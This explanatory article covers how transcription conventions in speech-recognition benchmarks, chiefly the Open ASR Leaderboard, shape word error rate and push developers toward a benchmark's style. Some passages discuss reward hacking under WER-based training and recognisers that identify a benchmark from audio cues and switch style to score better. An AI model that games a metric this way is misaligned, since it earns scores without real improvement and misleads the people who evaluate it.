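# How a benchmark's transcription convention shapes speech recognition systems

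## How speech recognition is scored and why two correct transcripts can differ

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) converts recorded speech into text. Dictation software, voice assistants, captioning services and tools that write up medical appointments rely on it. To compare speech recognisers, developers run them on recordings that people have transcribed, and count how many words of each machine's text differ from the human version, called the reference transcript. The usual measure is the word error rate (WER), and lower is better.

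This procedure treats the reference as the right answer, yet people write speech down differently for different purposes. A speech therapist may want every "um" and restart included, while someone dictating an email wants them left out. Each benchmark (a fixed set of recordings and references used to compare systems) follows a transcription convention, a particular way of writing speech down. A recogniser that follows another convention loses points on words it recognised correctly. A developer can therefore climb a ranking either by recognising speech better or by writing it down more as the benchmark's transcribers did. That makes speech recognition a likely place for Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less useful once people optimise for it. Evidence is needed to establish whether this has happened and whether it makes transcripts worse under other conventions,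 and much of that evidence depends on the details of scoring.

### Counting errors

A scoring program first has to decide which word of the output corresponds to which word of the reference. It looks for the alignment that needs the fewest edits, and it allows three kinds of edit. In a substitution, the output has a different word from the one in the reference. In a deletion, the output lacks a word that the reference has. In an insertion, the output has a word with no counterpart in the reference. Choi, Teleki and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single Ground Truth*, give the standard formula:

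$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here S, D and I are the numbers of substitutions, deletions and insertions, and N is the number of words in the reference.

Programs find the minimum with the Levenshtein distance, which they apply to words instead of letters. Let $d(i,j)$ be the fewest edits between the first $i$ words of the reference and the first $j$ words of the output. With nothing on one side, every word on the other side is an edit, so $d(i,0)=i$ and $d(0,j)=j$. Otherwise

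$$d(i,j)=\min\{\,d(i-1,j)+1,\;\; d(i,j-1)+1,\;\; d(i-1,j-1)+c\,\}$$

where $c$ is 0 if the two words are the same and 1 if they are not. The three options are a deletion, an insertion, and a match or substitution. The program fills in the whole table, and the last cell holds S + D + I.

*Style-agnostic evaluation of ASR using multiple reference transcripts* (McNamara, del Río Fernández and colleagues, 2024) points out that two words count as the same only if their characters match exactly. The scoring formula therefore treats "two" and "2" as no more alike than "two" and an unrelated word.

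Every reference word is counted as a hit, a substitution or a deletion, so those counts add up to N, the number of reference words. WER also counts insertions as errors, so it can exceed 100%. *Unadapted Multilingual ASR on a Garrusi Kurdish Evaluation Set* (2026) reports an extreme case in which the recogniser wrote Kurdish in Arabic script but the reference was in Latin script. None of the 9,763 reference words matched, and WER was 111.70%. Changing only the written form of the output then turned some substitutions into hits.

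All edits also weigh the same. Against the reference "this is a cat", the outputs "this is the cat" and "this is a cap" both score 25%, in an example from *mu-bench* (2026), although only "cap" changes the meaning. The same thing happens with real systems. Zhong and Bezzam (2026), in *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard*, compared two well-known recognisers on 300 workplace recordings full of file paths, phone numbers and the like. Both came out near 10% WER. One preserved 87.31% of the values a user would need exactly, the other 78.81%. (Their check for those values accepts any form from which a reader could recover the value, so the gap is not a matter of writing style.)

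### One sentence, two transcripts

Suppose someone says, "I, um, I want two tickets." A verbatim transcript keeps disfluencies (fillers, repetitions, false starts and repairs), so it has all six words. A clean transcript drops them and has four: "I want two tickets". Two recognisers can therefore produce different transcripts without misrecognising anything, if one writes verbatim text and the other writes clean text.

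| Reference | Clean output: "I want two tickets" | Verbatim output: "I um I want two tickets" |
|---|---|---|
| Clean (4 words) | 0/4 = 0% | 2/4 = 50% |
| Verbatim (6 words) | 2/6 = 33% | 0/6 = 0% |
| Clean, after deleting "um" from both texts (4 words) | 0/4 = 0% | 1/4 = 25% |
| Verbatim, after deleting "um" from both texts (5 words) | 1/5 = 20% | 0/5 = 0% |

Each recogniser scores perfectly against one reference and poorly against the other. Output that is cleaner than the reference produces deletions, and output that is fuller produces insertions. The same two words give an error rate of 33% against the verbatim reference but 50% against the clean one, because the clean reference is shorter and so N is smaller.

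The last two rows show the effect of a common remedy, deleting "um" before scoring. This removes only part of the penalty, because a program that looks for fillers does not delete the repeated "I", which is an ordinary English word.

### Who needs which convention

Rev, a transcription company whose researchers worked on both the Choi and McNamara papers, sells transcripts in several of these conventions. Its style guide, which McNamara and colleagues quote, defines verbatim as "exactly what you hear", including filler words, stutters, interjections and repetitions. By default, Rev lightly edits its transcripts for readability.

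Clinicians are the clearest case of people who need verbatim text. People with aphasia, a language impairment that often follows a stroke, restart, search for words and correct themselves. A recogniser that omits these features removes information that clinicians use. Choi and colleagues note that the features help clinicians diagnose aphasia, track recovery and distinguish subtypes.

For a voice command or a dictated message, by contrast, the user wants the text they meant, so a transcribed stutter is a fault. *What Counts as an Error?* (2026), which deals with stuttered and other atypical speech, accepts both the intended and the verbatim transcript as valid references, and notes that many studies use the intended one without stating that this is a choice. Clean transcripts usually suit captions too, because viewers have to keep up with the speaker.

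A legal transcript, as Choi and colleagues describe it, keeps hedges and exact phrasing that may matter as evidence, such as the difference between "I think" and "I know". It may still smooth a slip that doesn't affect meaning, changing "I was go– going" to "I was going". If the transcriber keeps hesitation markers but smooths repairs, the request at the counter might become "um, I want two tickets". The clean output and the verbatim output both score 20% against that five-word reference. Medical documentation keeps a patient's description of symptoms word for word but drops the fillers around it, so conventions differ in what they remove as well as in how much.

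Choi and colleagues count a convention as legitimate only if professional guidelines or standards codify it, its choices serve an identifiable purpose, and nobody built it after the fact to make a particular system look good or bad. Leaving out every third word, for example, serves no identifiable purpose. Without a test like this, someone could excuse any error by saying that the reference used a different convention.

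### Spelling, numbers and other small choices

Two transcribers who agree about disfluencies can still differ in many ways. *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition* (Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird) lists forms that sound identical and are equally correct: "1" and "one", "Mr" and "Mister", "honor" and "honour", "any one" and "anyone". Transcribers can also differ on contractions ("I'm" or "I am"), capital letters and punctuation. If a scoring program compares raw text, it marks two of the four words in "i want two tickets" wrong against "I want two tickets.", one for the capital and one for the full stop.

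A transcription choice that changes the number of words can add more than one error. If the reference has "any one" and the output has "anyone", the scoring program counts a substitution and a deletion. Suppose a recogniser makes two real mistakes in a passage of 100 words, for a WER of 2%. If the reference also spells out "nineteen ninety nine" where the output has "1999", that adds one substitution and two deletions, and WER rises to 5%. Three of the five errors then come from how the year is written. *The Hidden Cost of Digits* (2026), a study of this problem, notes that WER on benchmarks of clear speech is approaching zero, and that as it falls, such differences can make up a larger share of it.

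Evaluators usually handle these differences with a normaliser, a program that rewrites both the output and the reference into a common form before the scoring program compares them. It removes punctuation, puts everything in lower case and applies a list of rules. The most widely used normaliser comes with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. For English, its rules delete fillers such as "um" and "uh", expand contractions, standardise numbers and change British spellings to American ones. Most of these rules are specific to English, and equivalents can be hard to write for other languages. In Polish, for instance, number words change their endings with the grammar of the sentence.

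A normaliser can remove only the differences its rules cover. Spelling variants are easy to handle with a list of pairs. Disfluencies are harder because they often contain real words. McNamara and colleagues had to add steps to the Whisper rules to catch stutters, repeated words and phrases like "you know". Even then, the rules missed repetitions of three or more words, as well as stretches of crosstalk that the human transcriber had written down and the recogniser had skipped. Rules that delete "like" and "so" as fillers also risk removing meaningful words, since speakers often use both in other ways.

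### The Open ASR Leaderboard

A public leaderboard is a table comparing systems that were run on the same recordings and scored by the same rules. The most prominent one for speech recognition is the Open ASR Leaderboard, which Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and data sets, launched in September 2023. It had drawn more than 710,000 visits by May 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026). *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025, since updated) describes its design. As of 27 March 2026, the leaderboard covered 86 systems, 74 of them open-source, from 26 organisations. It used 12 data sets in three tracks: short English recordings, long English recordings, and five other European languages.

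Developers who want a place submit evaluation scripts together with their own results, and the maintainers run the scripts again before they add the system. The leaderboard also reports speed, but the default order is by accuracy. In the main track, for English clips of up to about 30 seconds, the March version used these test sets:

| Test set | Speech | Hours | What the original transcripts keep |
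|---|---|---|---|
| AMI | Meetings | 9 | Punctuation, casing, disfluencies |
| Earnings22 | Company earnings calls | 5 | Punctuation, casing, disfluencies |
| GigaSpeech | Audiobooks, podcasts, YouTube | 40 | Punctuation, disfluencies |
| TED-LIUM v3 | TED talks | 3 | Disfluencies |
| SPGISpeech | Financial meetings | 100 | Punctuation, casing |
| VoxPopuli | European Parliament speeches | 5 | Punctuation |
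| LibriSpeech (clean) | Audiobooks | 5.4 | None of these |
| LibriSpeech (other) | Noisier audiobooks | 5.1 | None of these |

The references therefore don't share a convention. Four of the eight sets keep at least some disfluencies and four do not. This hardly matters for LibriSpeech, since people reading a book aloud produce few disfluencies, but it matters more for meetings, earnings calls and parliamentary speeches. A recogniser that transcribes every repetition should do well on AMI and badly on SPGISpeech, and one that always removes disfluencies should do the opposite.

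Srivastav and colleagues deal with the differences by passing every output and every reference through a single normaliser, which closely follows Whisper's. It removes punctuation, casing and filler words and standardises numbers and spelling. It does not remove repetitions or repairs, so the repeated "I" in the ticket request would still count.

The leaderboard then computes a WER for each set and takes the unweighted average, so three hours of TED talks count as much as 100 hours of financial meetings. Systems are ranked by that average, lowest first. In March 2026 the leader, Cohere Labs Transcribe, stood at 5.42% and the tenth system, from NVIDIA, at 6.05%. The gap of 0.63 points is about one word in 160, small enough that a difference in how systems write the same words could account for it.

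In May 2026 Hugging Face expanded the set of tests with recordings that developers cannot see, though the default average leaves them out. The English results have included the workplace recordings of Voice Code Bench since 2 December 2026.

### Three sources of a bad score

When the output differs from the reference, the recogniser may have made a mistake, the reference may contain one, or the two may follow different transcription conventions. Word error rate (WER) combines all three kinds of difference in a single figure.

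A recognition error is a failure to transcribe what the speaker said. Transcribing "this is a cat" as "this is a cap" is an error under any convention.

Two transcripts differ in convention when both are faithful to the audio and only their form differs, as with "I want two tickets" and "I, um, I want two tickets". Convention matching is a recogniser's tendency to produce whichever form the reference uses when the audio allows either. It can lower the recogniser's WER without any change in how well it recognises words.

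A reference error is a point where the reference contradicts the recording. Lebryk and colleagues give an example from VoxPopuli in which the speaker audibly opens with "Thank you, Mr President" but the reference begins at "Mr President". The reference has 16 words, so a recogniser that transcribes the whole sentence correctly gets two insertions and a WER of 12.5%. Such errors are common in VoxPopuli. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) reports 1,113 places, in 745 test clips, where four independent recognisers all disagreed with the reference in the same way. These places were flagged automatically and some will be false alarms, though the researchers compared a sample with human annotations. They estimate that the flagged places affect roughly 3% of all reference words, which is large compared with scores of 5% or 6%.

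Reference errors can be hard to tell from conventions. Leaving out courtesies is a convention if an editor of parliamentary records does it consistently and a mistake if it happens only now and then, so a single missing "Thank you" could be either. Another VoxPopuli reference contains an error that no convention explains, with "more than 1 amendments" where the speaker said "one thousand six hundred".

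## Theory: why a fixed reference rewards one style of output

How strongly a benchmark's convention influences developers depends mainly on how many disfluencies the normaliser leaves in and how many recognition errors remain.

### Goodhart's law and its variants

In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each bank tended to pick the definition of money that had shown the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The British economist Charles Goodhart noticed that the breakdown seemed worst for the definitions the banks had picked, as he recalls in an account reposted online as *Goodhart's law* (2018). At a conference in Sydney that year he remarked, in what he says he meant as a throwaway line, that an observed regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it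 for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers in 1976, lists his paper as the first to mention Goodhart's law.

The wording most people know comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. In *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article about audits of British universities, she wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Hugging Face put that sentence at the top of its May 2026 post about the Open ASR Leaderboard.

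Neither wording explains why the measure fails. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) separate four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They add that these often occur together, and that the categories don't match what Goodhart originally discussed. Some of the mechanisms describe a transcription convention much better than others.

Regressional Goodhart is the effect of noise in a measure. If a measure equals the goal plus some random error, picking the top scorers also means picking lucky ones. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. The system at the top of a leaderboard probably owes part of its lead to luck, and the lead will tend to shrink on new recordings. A transcription convention differs from random error because it recurs across clips, so a developer can learn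 it and aim for it. Style acts like noise only when developers chose it for reasons unrelated to the benchmark, so that some systems happen to match and others don't.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the noise model $M = G + \xi$, where M is the measure, G the goal and ξ the discrepancy between them. If ξ follows a normal distribution, optimising M does little harm. If very large discrepancies are common enough, M and G become negatively correlated among the top scorers, so pursuing a still higher M lowers G. Transcription style can't do this kind of damage because the discrepancy is bounded. By matching a convention, a recogniser can gain at most the number of words on which the conventions differ.

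In extremal Goodhart, optimisation moves systems into a range where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. Speech recognition partly fits this pattern. When recognisers got a third of all words wrong, a clearly lower WER almost certainly meant a better recogniser. Near 5%, differences in style and errors in the references account for a much larger share of the remaining WER. VoxPopuli has so many faulty references that a model scoring below 3% must be reproducing some of the faults, according to *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*.

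Causal Goodhart, in which someone acts on the measure without acting on the goal, fits best. A teacher who changes students' grades does this. Similarly, a filter that deletes repeated words from finished transcripts lowers WER on a clean benchmark without making the recogniser any better at recognising words. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe measures that have an additional cause unrelated to the goal. WER is one of these, since it depends on style as well as recognition. When an authority rewards the measure and people respond by changing the additional cause, Manheim and Garrabrant call the result a cobra effect. The name comes from a story about colonial India, where the British supposedly paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

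Cobra effects belong to the adversarial group, in which a second party with its own goals responds to the measure. A developer who tunes a system to rank higher on a benchmark is such a party, whatever their intentions. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses "adversarial" more narrowly, for a model that actively manipulates its own score. A recogniser can acquire a transcription convention without such manipulation, by imitating its training transcripts.

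All four variants of Goodhart's law assume a single true goal, but transcription has several. Breeding cobras for a bounty benefits only the breeder, whereas many people want clean transcripts. A benchmark with clean references measures the right thing for them and is a problem only for people who need another convention.

### When it pays to write a repetition

Take the repeated "I" in "I, um, I want two tickets", and suppose the recording leaves no doubt that the speaker said it twice. Let q be the probability that the reference keeps a repetition like this one. Writing the second "I" costs an insertion whenever the reference lacks it, and omitting it costs a deletion whenever the reference has it. The expected numbers of errors are therefore

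$$E[\text{errors} \mid \text{write}] = 1-q, \qquad E[\text{errors} \mid \text{omit}] = q.$$

Writing the word is the better choice only if $1-q < q$, which means $q > 1/2$.

The rule doesn't depend on whether the speaker said the word, because that was certain from the start. A small change in how a benchmark's transcribers worked can reverse the best output for every clip. If references keep 51% of repetitions, the recogniser with the best expected score writes every one of them, and if they keep 49%, it writes none. Matching the references' proportion gives a worse score. With q = 0.6, always writing the repetition produces an average of 0.4 errors per repetition, while writing a random 60% of them produces 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48.

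Speech researchers have used the same reasoning for decades to handle words that a recogniser is unsure about. In *Finding consensus in speech recognition*, Mangu, Brill and Stolcke align many candidate transcripts, add up the probability of each word at each position, and choose the most probable option, which can be no word at all. Given the alignment, this minimises the expected number of word errors, but the result may not be the most probable sentence. In their example, the most probable sentence was "I do inside", while choosing position by position gave "by doing fine". The speaker had said "I'm doing fine".

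Mangu and colleagues dealt with uncertainty about what the speaker said. Uncertainty about what the transcriber wrote enters the calculation in the same way. Suppose a benchmark mixes the work of several transcribers, so that its references keep 30% of fillers and 70% of repetitions. The best-scoring output drops "um" and keeps the second "I", giving "I I want two tickets", which may not follow any convention a customer would ask for.

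When q is between 0 and 1, a recogniser that can't tell which references keep the repetition also has a minimum expected error, equal to the smaller of q and 1 − q. In *Investigating Transcription Normalization in the Faetar ASR Benchmark*, Peckham, Ong and colleagues (2025) warn that a benchmark in Faetar, a language with little transcribed speech, may have this kind of "irreducible error rate". The benchmark's transcribers sometimes wrote down the sounds they heard and sometimes the standard form of the word. The test set contains both, and the audio doesn't determine which form the reference will have.

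The rule rests on several simplifications:

- **The recogniser is certain.** Suppose it is only 80% sure that the speaker repeated the word, and references keep 60% of real repetitions. The chance that the reference contains the word is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and omitting it becomes the better choice. Mumbled disfluencies therefore drop out first, even on a fairly verbatim benchmark.
- **Each repetition adds or removes exactly one error.** In practice a single changed word can alter how the rest of the sentence lines up. An omitted repetition next to a wrongly added word may count as one substitution instead of two errors.
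- **The length of the reference doesn't matter.** Verbatim references are longer, so each error against them counts for slightly less. If a clean version has 100 words and the verbatim version 108, and a leaderboard averages the two percentages, the threshold moves from 0.5 to about 0.52.
- **The normaliser leaves the word alone.** If it deletes "um" from both texts, as the Open ASR Leaderboard's does, WER creates no pressure in either direction on "um". The pressure falls on repetitions and repairs.

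### A hundred words of ordinary speech

Suppose a speaker says 100 content words and 8 one-word disfluencies that the normaliser doesn't remove. The table shows the WER for two recognisers, one that gets 5 of the content words wrong and one that makes no recognition errors, when each keeps the disfluencies and when it drops them.

| Output | Verbatim reference (108 words) | Clean reference (100 words) |
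|---|---|---|
| 5 recognition errors, keeps disfluencies | 5/108 = 4.6% | 13/100 = 13% |
| 5 recognition errors, drops disfluencies | 13/108 = 12.0% | 5/100 = 5% |
| No recognition errors, keeps disfluencies | 0/108 = 0% | 8/100 = 8% |
| No recognition errors, drops disfluencies | 8/108 = 7.4% | 0/100 = 0% |

A developer whose recogniser keeps disfluencies starts with an error rate of 13% on the clean benchmark. Fixing all 5 recognition errors would lower it to 8%, while dropping the disfluencies would lower it to 5%, with the same 5 words still wrong. The recogniser would then outrank one that makes no mistakes and writes down everything the speaker said. The verbatim benchmark rewards the opposite choice, so a flawless recogniser that writes clean text (7.4%) ranks below a flawed one that writes verbatim text (4.6%).

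In this example, changing style is worth more than perfect recognition because 8 is greater than 5. If the normaliser had removed 5 of the 8 disfluencies as fillers, the verbatim-style recogniser would start at 8%. Switching style would then take it to 5%, and fixing the recognition errors would take it to 3%. Normalisers therefore weaken the pressure to change style, while better recognition strengthens it relative to the pressure to fix recognition errors. A developer can also probably teach a recogniser to leave out repetitions far more easily than eliminate its last few recognition errors.

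### Two benchmarks with opposite conventions

One might hope that opposite conventions would cancel out in a leaderboard's average and leave no reason to prefer either style.

Suppose a leaderboard gives equal weight to two benchmarks with equally many disfluencies. The verbatim benchmark's reference transcripts keep 95% of them (q = 0.95) and the clean one's keep 5% (q = 0.05). A recogniser that always writes disfluencies makes 0.05 errors per disfluency on the verbatim benchmark and 0.95 on the clean one, an average of 0.5. If it always omits them, the two error rates swap and the average is the same. Writing each disfluency with any fixed probability also gives an average of 0.5. No fixed policy has an advantage, so in that sense the conventions do cancel out.

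But a recogniser that can tell which benchmark a clip comes from, and that writes disfluencies only for the verbatim one, makes 0.05 errors per disfluency on both. With 8 disfluencies per 100 words, that is 0.4 errors instead of 4. The saving of about 3.6 points is nearly six times the gap that separated first from tenth place on the Open ASR Leaderboard in March 2026. (The real saving would be smaller, because some of its test sets contain little spontaneous speech.)

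The recogniser doesn't have to identify the benchmark perfectly. If it is right with probability a, the expected number of errors per disfluency is

$$0.05a + 0.95(1-a) = 0.95 - 0.9a.$$

At a = 0.8 that is 0.23 errors, less than half as many as under any fixed policy. Any accuracy better than chance helps. The incentive remains when the mix of benchmarks is uneven. With three clean benchmarks and one verbatim one, always omitting disfluencies produces 0.275 errors on average, while identifying the benchmark still produces 0.05. A leaderboard with this mix pushes recognisers that can't switch conventions towards the majority one, and gives those that can switch a further advantage.

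Recordings contain many clues to their source, such as the echo of a parliamentary chamber or the steady pace of an audiobook. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) argues that because the audio can't determine which of two spellings is correct, a model that matches each benchmark's choice must be able to identify the benchmark. That inference may be slightly too strong. A model that writes "Mister" in novels and "Mr" in political speeches might have learned the usual spelling in each genre without identifying a particular data set. Experiments that vary the voice and the recording conditions can distinguish these possibilities, and some recognisers do change their output in response to cues specific to a benchmark.

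Recognising a data set is different from memorising it. A recogniser that identifies the benchmark but has no information about individual clips can't do better than 0.05 errors per disfluency here, while one that has memorised the transcripts can reach zero. Tuning to a benchmark's acoustic conditions differs from both. A recogniser tuned to parliamentary microphones gets fewer content words wrong on recordings made with them, and perhaps more wrong elsewhere, whichever style it writes in.

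### How the pressure reaches a recogniser

Developers can pass a benchmark's convention on to a recogniser without deciding to, and most of the ways this can happen don't require access to the test transcripts.

A recogniser learns to write the way its training transcripts are written. Hugging Face warns of developers who look for training data that closely resembles one test set in order to raise their average score. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a systematic way to do such a search for language models. The method turns each benchmark question and its answer into a short document, then converts these and the candidate training documents into lists of numbers, so that developers can find training text that resembles the benchmark. Training on recordings similar to those in a test set may well make a recogniser better at recognising speech,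 but such recordings also tend to come with a similar transcription convention.

Developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training and pick one to release. Suppose one checkpoint makes 5 recognition errors per 100 words and transcribes the speaker's 8 disfluencies, while another makes 6 errors and omits the disfluencies. If the benchmark's reference transcripts leave out disfluencies, each one transcribed counts as an error, so the checkpoints have word error rates of 13% and 6%. A developer who chooses by word error rate would release the second, even though it makes more recognition errors.

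**Post-processing.** A program can rewrite the output after recognition. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* recounts that earlier speech recognition systems had separate rewriting steps for each benchmark. Evaluators ended much of this by applying one procedure to all test sets. The paper argues that this change led the models themselves to match each benchmark's conventions.

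**Training on the metric.** In reinforcement learning, a model produces several attempts and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Speech Recognition* (2025) uses negative WER as the score, partly because such a simple rule should help to avoid reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in unintended ways. A fixed formula removes the risk of fooling a learned judge, but the model still learns whatever transcription convention the references follow. In a reference of N words, writing a clearly audible repeated word instead of leaving it out changes the expected score by (2q − 1)/N, where q is the probability that the reference includes the repetition. Writing it therefore raises the expected score only when q exceeds 1/2.

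**Publication and purchase by rank.** Even if no developer tuned a system to the benchmark, readers of a leaderboard would still favour systems that happen to share its convention. Customers buy those systems and researchers build on them, while equally good systems that use another style get less attention. Hugging Face cautions that no single model suits every use and that a lower score in one respect doesn't make a model worse overall.

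### Preparing for a test and leaking its answers

Not all of this is cheating. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish leakage from training on the test task in language models, and the distinction also applies well to speech recognition. Leakage means that test data gets into the training data, which researchers agree shouldn't happen. Training on the test task means using knowledge of what kind of test is coming, for example by adding question-and-answer text to the training data or choosing the mix of data that gives the best benchmark results. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider this acceptable, or at least unavoidable. They compare it to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organisers didn't ban altitude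 training, and other athletes took it up.

Acceptable preparation can still distort a comparison. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 language models on MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions about world knowledge, and GSM8K, which has math problems. Models trained after November 2023 beat older ones trained with the same amount of computation by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. When the researchers gave every model the same additional training on similar questions, the gap shrank to about half a point on each. Training dates alone can't establish what the newer models had seen, so the researchers also tested whether the additional training could create such a gap. They gave it only to copies of some older models, which produced gaps of about 9 and 22 points, and then gave it to all the models in that comparison, which erased the gaps.

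A further experiment is the most relevant to conventions. Two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, are usually scored by checking which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question, without showing it the list of options. Newer models had no advantage under this procedure, but they led by 12 and 11 points when the researchers presented the same questions as multiple choice. Leaked answers are an unlikely explanation, since they should have helped under both procedures. The newer models had apparently become better at a particular form of question, much as a recogniser can become better at producing a particular form of transcript.

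The same remedy would also apply to speech recognition. Evaluators could give every recogniser the same modest amount of training on transcripts in the benchmark's convention before comparing them, which should remove any lead that came from style. For language models, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, found that this makes model rankings more consistent across benchmarks. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar effect from a method that needs no training data. Still, Zhang and colleagues say that testing models without this extra training remains useful for judging how they will perform when deployed. This is relevant to commercial captioning services, because outsiders usually can't retrain them and customers get whatever convention the service was built with.

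### Where the argument predicts no cost

Matching a benchmark's convention should do harm only when conventions conflict over how to transcribe something the speaker said. Conventions for disfluencies rarely conflict in audiobooks, because narrators seldom stumble.

The argument also depends on the recogniser being unable to switch styles. A recogniser with a setting for verbatim or clean output could do well on both kinds of benchmark, and serve both a speech therapist and someone dictating an email. But the user has to control the setting. A recogniser that switches only when a recording resembles, say, a parliamentary debate doesn't help the therapist, because it will transcribe the patient's speech in its default style.

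Another condition for Goodhart's law to apply is that the user wants a different style of transcript from the benchmark's. Someone dictating wants the same style. For them, the fall from 13% to 5% in the example above is a real improvement, because they have eight fewer words to delete by hand.

Software can imperfectly turn a verbatim transcript into a clean one, but nobody can recover repetitions from a clean transcript without going back to the recording. Rewarding clean output should therefore harm clinicians who need the repetitions more than rewarding verbatim output harms people who dictate.

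The arithmetic shows the direction of the pressure on developers but not its strength. Developers also have customers to satisfy, so a company that sells to clinics may keep disfluencies and accept a lower ranking. But anyone can test the argument without knowing how a system was trained, by scoring the same output against a careful reference in the other convention. A recogniser's lead should hold up if it comes from recognising more words correctly, and shrink or reverse if it comes from style. In the 100-word example, the output without disfluencies leads by 8 points against the clean reference and trails by 7.4 against the verbatim one.

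## The documentary record: scoring rules and how developers have fitted them

Scoring rules and code show which differences in written form evaluators stopped counting as errors. Papers describe some of what developers did about the remaining differences, but the leaderboard's own records contain little about how its top systems learned their transcription conventions.

### From NIST's rules to a recipe for every data set

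The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set the rules for many early evaluations. According to *ESB* (Gandhi, von Platen and Rush, 2022), its standard format by 1998 was single-case text without punctuation or numerals. Transcribers and recognisers both had to write "two", so scorers didn't have to decide whether "2" matched it. In its tests on telephone conversations, NIST also made hesitation sounds optional, so a recogniser wasn't penalised for leaving out an "um".

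NIST's scoring software could consult a list of equivalents for words with several acceptable forms. Du, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SpeechColab Leaderboard*, built a similar mechanism into their evaluation platform. If a recogniser writes "I'm gonna be OK", the program expands this into alternatives, with "I'm" or "I am", "gonna" or "going to", and so on. It then scores whichever combination fits the reference best. The reference itself stays as the transcriber wrote it, so adding to the list doesn't change the number of words in the denominator of WER. Du and colleagues preferred this to converting both texts to one standard form, partly because people disagree about which form should be the standard.

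Outside formal evaluations, researchers mostly trained and tested a system on one data set at a time, with text processing written for that data set. Gandhi and colleagues found ten different recipes for ten English data sets in Kaldi, a popular speech recognition toolkit. Each recipe had its own steps before and after recognition, and one wasn't public.

Systems built this way did badly on other kinds of speech. In *Rethinking Evaluation in ASR*, Likhomanenko, Xu and colleagues (2020) trained the same model design separately on five public sources of English speech, then on all five together. The version trained on LibriSpeech audiobooks had a WER of 2.8% on clean audiobooks and 27.1% on Switchboard, a set of telephone conversations. The version trained on telephone speech had a WER of 15.0% on the audiobooks and 7.7% on Switchboard. The version trained on all five sources had a WER of 3.0%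 on the audiobooks and 6.3% on Switchboard.

The study doesn't show how much of that gap comes from mismatched text processing, because its training sets differ in recording conditions, vocabulary and speaking style as well as in transcription. The researchers had also removed many differences in how the transcripts were written. Their models could output only the 26 letters, an apostrophe and a word boundary, which ruled out other punctuation, capitals and digits. For Common Voice, a set of sentences read aloud by volunteers, they also changed abbreviations such as "mr." to "mister" to match the other data sets.

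The combined model also did well on recordings from outside the benchmarks. On the easiest of three sets of social media videos from Facebook, where the researchers worked, it had a WER of 19.2%, compared with 17.1% for a model trained on 5,000 hours of such videos and 32.7% for the audiobook model. A better average over varied benchmarks can therefore reflect better recognition.

### One procedure for every test set

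Gandhi and colleagues at Hugging Face designed ESB (the End-to-end Speech Benchmark) to end the use of separate recipes for each data set. A system had to use the same architecture and text processing on every data set. Systems that followed these rules came within 2.6 points of the best systems tuned to a single data set.

ESB kept each data set's punctuation and capitals in the score. Every punctuation mark counted as a word, so leaving out a comma counted as a deletion. Gandhi and colleagues defended this by arguing that financial and legal transcripts need punctuation, and that the right mark can sometimes only be determined from the audio, since a rising pitch can turn a statement into a question.

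The Open ASR Leaderboard adopted test sets from ESB but not this method of scoring. Its normaliser follows Whisper's, so a system's rank no longer depends on punctuation, capitals, or the ability to tell a question from a statement by its tone.

OpenAI had developed those rules around its own recogniser. Deepgram, a competing vendor, quotes OpenAI's account of the process in its post *How OpenAI's Text Normalization Hides Whisper's True Word Error Rate*. Staff looked through transcripts for common patterns where plain WER "penalized Whisper models for an innocuous difference". Patterns that were common in other recognisers' output but rare in Whisper's were less likely to get a rule. The developers of Hyperion, another speech toolkit, call the number rule "Whisper-tailored" in *Text Normalization API* and replace it with one that spells numbers out, to suit a wider range of systems.

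### The leaderboard's rules, one by one

The table follows a version of the leaderboard's English normaliser that Hugging Face had online in June 2026.

| Rule | Difference that stops counting | Ability that stops being measured |
|---|---|---|
| Put text in lower case and remove punctuation | "Tickets?" and "tickets" | Marking names, sentence ends and questions |
| Delete text in brackets | "[laughter]" and nothing | Labelling sounds other than speech |
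| Delete 20 fillers | "um" or "mhm" and nothing | Recording hesitations and some one-word replies |
| Expand contractions | "gonna" and "going to" | Recording which form the speaker used |
| Expand titles | "Mr" and "Mister" | Following a house style for titles |
| Convert number words to digits | "twenty five" and "25" | Formatting numbers, and recording how someone read them out |
| Convert British spellings | "theatre" and "theater" | Keeping to one country's spelling |
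| Merge variant spellings of common names | Two spellings of one name | Spelling a particular person's name correctly |
| Join spaced-out acronyms and a few compounds | "B B C" and "BBC", "wi-fi" and "wifi" | Spacing such terms consistently |

Most people comparing general-purpose recognisers would probably accept most of these trade-offs, but the filler rule does more harm than it seems to. The original Whisper rules, which the Python package WhisperNormalizer reproduces, delete six fillers. Hugging Face's longer list includes "huh", "aha" and "uhuh", so "uh-huh" and "uh-uh" both disappear completely, although one means yes and the other no. A recogniser that drops a patient's answer to a doctor's question scores as well as one that records it.

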